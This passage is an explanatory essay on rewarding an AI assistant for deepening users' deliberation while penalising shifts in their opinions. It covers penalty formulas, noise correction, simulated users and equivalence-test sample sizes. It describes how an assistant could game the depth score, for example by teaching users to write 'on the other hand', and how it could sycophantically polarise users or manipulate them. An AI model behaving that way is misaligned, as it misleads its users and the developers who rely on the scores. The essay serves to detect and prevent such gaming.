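| Having a PSA test | -0.30 | -0.20 | -0.10 | 0.01 |
| Raising the minimum wage | 0 | -0.30 | +0.30 | 0.09 |
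| Moving for a better-paid job | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.10. If the depth gain is 0.4 and λ is 2, the reward is 0.4 - 2 × 0.10 = 0.2. If the briefing alone produces a depth gain of 0.25, its reward is also 0.25, because its gaps are zero by definition, and the developer would do better to hand out the briefing. With λ at 1, the assistant's reward rises to 0.3, which is higher than the briefing's. Whoever sets λ therefore decides how much slant is acceptable in return for deeper thought, and that decision can't be settled by experiment.

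On the minimum wage, the assistant did not change average opinion at all and received the largest penalty. The penalty is deliberate, because the briefing shows that people become less supportive when they learn the main facts and arguments. An assistant that leaves their opinion unchanged has probably omitted some of those facts and arguments or persuaded people to dismiss them.

A simpler formula would penalise every shift in people's views, without subtracting the shift the briefing caused. The assistant would then lose no reward on the minimum wage question but would lose some on the job question, where it moved people exactly as far as the briefing did. Training on that formula would entrench people's errors, because the penalty would grow each time the model corrected a cancer patient's faith in the mushroom extract. The model would learn to avoid telling people things that many of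 them don't know.

Like a deliberative poll's briefing, the briefing can be slanted or contain outdated evidence, and training would pass these flaws on to the assistant. The developer would have to keep the briefings up to date and would need people from all sides to agree on their contents.

Squaring the gaps stops a tilt on one issue from cancelling out an opposite tilt on another, but it doesn't show whether the tilts consistently favor one political side. An assistant that leans 0.1 to the left on all 20 issues gets the same penalty as one that leans left on ten and right on ten by the same amount, so the developer should also check the average left-right lean.

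The formula also misses sycophancy, which can push supporters and opponents further apart without moving the average, as with assistant C. ChatGPT's memory could have this effect if its slanted answers influence voters. The remedy is to calculate the gap separately for supporters and opponents, comparing each group with briefing readers who started on the same side. This also accounts for the fact that people who give extreme first answers often give milder second ones.

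### How noise inflates the penalty

Nobody can observe a shift exactly. Researchers estimate it from a limited number of people, and squaring the estimate turns errors in either direction into a penalty. When the true gap is zero, an estimate of +0.1 and an estimate of -0.1 both add 0.01. With n people in each group and answers measured in standard deviations, the average squared gap is

true gap² + 2/n

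With 100 people per group, noise adds 0.02 to the penalty for each issue, as much as a true gap of 0.14 would. Over 50 issues, noise adds 1.0, while a real tilt of 0.1 on every issue would add only 0.5, so most of the penalty would come from noise.

The extra penalty from noise can distort the ranking of candidate assistants because it depends on how much their users vary. Researchers might score how far each person moved, for example. An assistant whose users reconsider and change their minds in both directions, each for their own reasons, will have more scattered scores, and so a noisier average, than one whose users barely think and nearly all score zero. The first assistant is penalized more even if neither has any lean. Noise therefore brings back the penalty on changing one's mind that subtracting the briefing was meant to remove.

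The developer can correct this by estimating the noise and subtracting it, or by splitting the participants at random into two halves, estimating the gap in each half, and multiplying the two estimates instead of squaring one. Because the errors in the two halves are independent, they cancel out on average. If the true gap is zero and the halves give +0.15 and -0.12, the product is -0.018, and over many repetitions such products average zero. The corrected penalty is still imprecise, but it no longer favours assistants that leave people unmoved.

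### How a model could inflate the depth score

Training reinforces whatever raises a model's reward, including behaviour the developer didn't intend. If the developer measures depth by counting the considerations users list afterwards, the assistant could give everyone a list of 15 and ask them to repeat it in their own words. It could also raise trivial points, such as the colour of the buses in the new city. If a language model scores the users' answers, the assistant could teach people to write "on the other hand" and "I may be wrong about this", which sound thoughtful even if the writer hasn't thought about the question.

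To make the score harder to game, researchers can question users a day later, without the transcript, and count only the considerations they can connect to their decision. For example, a person who has really weighed their partner's wishes should be able to say whether they would choose differently if the partner wanted to go. Human raters can check a sample of the answers without knowing which group each came from. Researchers can also keep one measure of depth out of training. If the trained measure keeps rising and the other doesn't, the model has probably learned to raise its score without deepening users' thinking.

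No single measure of depth is safe to train on, because a person's thinking can become deeper in one respect but not in another. In Yeo and colleagues' experiment on video games, questions about people's own past led them to cover more themes but seldom to cover both sides. An assistant rewarded for the number of themes would have learned to ask about the past.

### Replacing people with simulated users

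Training an assistant to avoid pushing a view is hard in practice because training scores individual replies, often millions of them, while measuring a directional shift in opinion takes an experiment on a group of people. A developer could run experiments on a few finished versions of the assistant and keep the best, but that is more selection than training. To score every reply, the developer would need a model that predicts how people will respond.

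Shen and colleagues gave four current models the real conversations and each person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was between 0.38 and 0.46, so the predictions clearly carried some information. But their typical error was still 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale. Actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so ignoring the conversation and always predicting the average change would have given a typical error of about 22.

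Large individual errors matter less for a group average. If the errors were independent, averaging 1,700 predictions with a typical error of 20 points would leave an error of only about half a point. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, however. On average, GPT-4o predicted 1.3 to 1.6 points too little movement toward the belief statement, and Llama 3.1 predicted 1.9 to 2.8 points too much. If beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points, a developer looking for a shift of 0.1 standard deviations is looking for 2.5 points, and Llama's bias alone could be larger than that.

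Llama's errors depended on the kind of conversation and were worse when the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal, so they may not cancel out, as a constant bias would, when the developer subtracts the briefing's predicted shift from the assistant's. All four models were least accurate when the chatbot used personal details for a benign purpose, much as a well-meaning assistant that remembers its users would, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. Giving the models people's personality scores and demographic details did not consistently improve their predictions.

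A full simulation is harder still, because the model must also write the user's messages, whereas these models could read what real people had typed. An assistant trained against a simulated user will learn to say things that don't change the simulated user's view, but some of them may still sway a real person. In a related test of influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive in its September 2026 system card, partly because the targets were simulated.

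Developers can probably use simulated users to rule out versions of an assistant with a large, obvious bias, which is close to how Hewitt and colleagues plan to use them. Tests with simulated users can't establish that an assistant is neutral.

### Testing for neutrality

The final test therefore needs enough human participants to detect a shift. Small studies easily miss one, so if "no significant difference" counted as a pass, a developer could pass by recruiting very few people.

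An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the developer. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the smallest gap that would matter. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap between the assistant's users and the briefing's readers. The assistant passes only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two tests, one for each direction, each with a 5% risk of passing an assistant whose true gap is as large as the margin.

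With a margin of 0.1 standard deviations, three experiments might turn out as follows:

| People per group | Estimated gap | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Passes the equivalence test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | -0.23 to 0.23 | No | No |
| 1,713 | 0.02 | -0.04 to 0.08 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.06 | Yes | Yes |

The smallest experiment found no gap but still failed the test, because its data were also consistent with a gap of 0.2. With fewer than about 540 people per group, the interval is too wide to fit within the margin, so no result could pass. The largest experiment detected a real gap, but the researchers had decided in advance that a gap of that size was too small to matter.

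To give a perfectly neutral assistant an 80% chance of passing, the researchers need

2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,713 people per group

The 1.645 comes from allowing a 5% risk in each direction of wrongly passing an assistant. The 1.282 comes from allowing a 20% risk of wrongly failing a neutral one, split between the two directions. An assistant with a true gap of 0.05 would have only about a 43% chance of passing an experiment of this size.

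If opinion on a question is evenly split and follows a bell curve, a shift equal to the margin of 0.1 standard deviations would move about 4% of people from one side to the other, or 40,000 out of a million users. A developer who finds that too many could halve the margin, which would quadruple the number of participants needed, to about 6,850 per group.

Adjusting for people's starting opinions greatly reduces the number of people the test needs. If first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variation in the second, and about 620 people per group are enough. But the developer would need that many per group on each side of the issue to rule out a sycophantic assistant that pushes supporters and opponents apart.

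Testing many issues requires even more people. A perfectly neutral assistant with an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 independent issues would pass on all of them only about 1% of the time. Raising that overall chance to 80% would take about 3,500 people per group for each issue, or 140,000 in all, without adjusting for starting opinions. A developer could instead set the margin for the average gap across issues, but might then miss a serious tilt on one subject.

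An assistant could also pass this test without deepening anyone's deliberation. On any issue where the briefing leaves average opinion unchanged, an assistant that gave only irrelevant replies would be equivalent to it. The same experiment should therefore test whether users deliberated more deeply than the control group. This requires comparatively few participants, since about 175 per group give an 80% chance of detecting a depth gain of 0.3 standard deviations.
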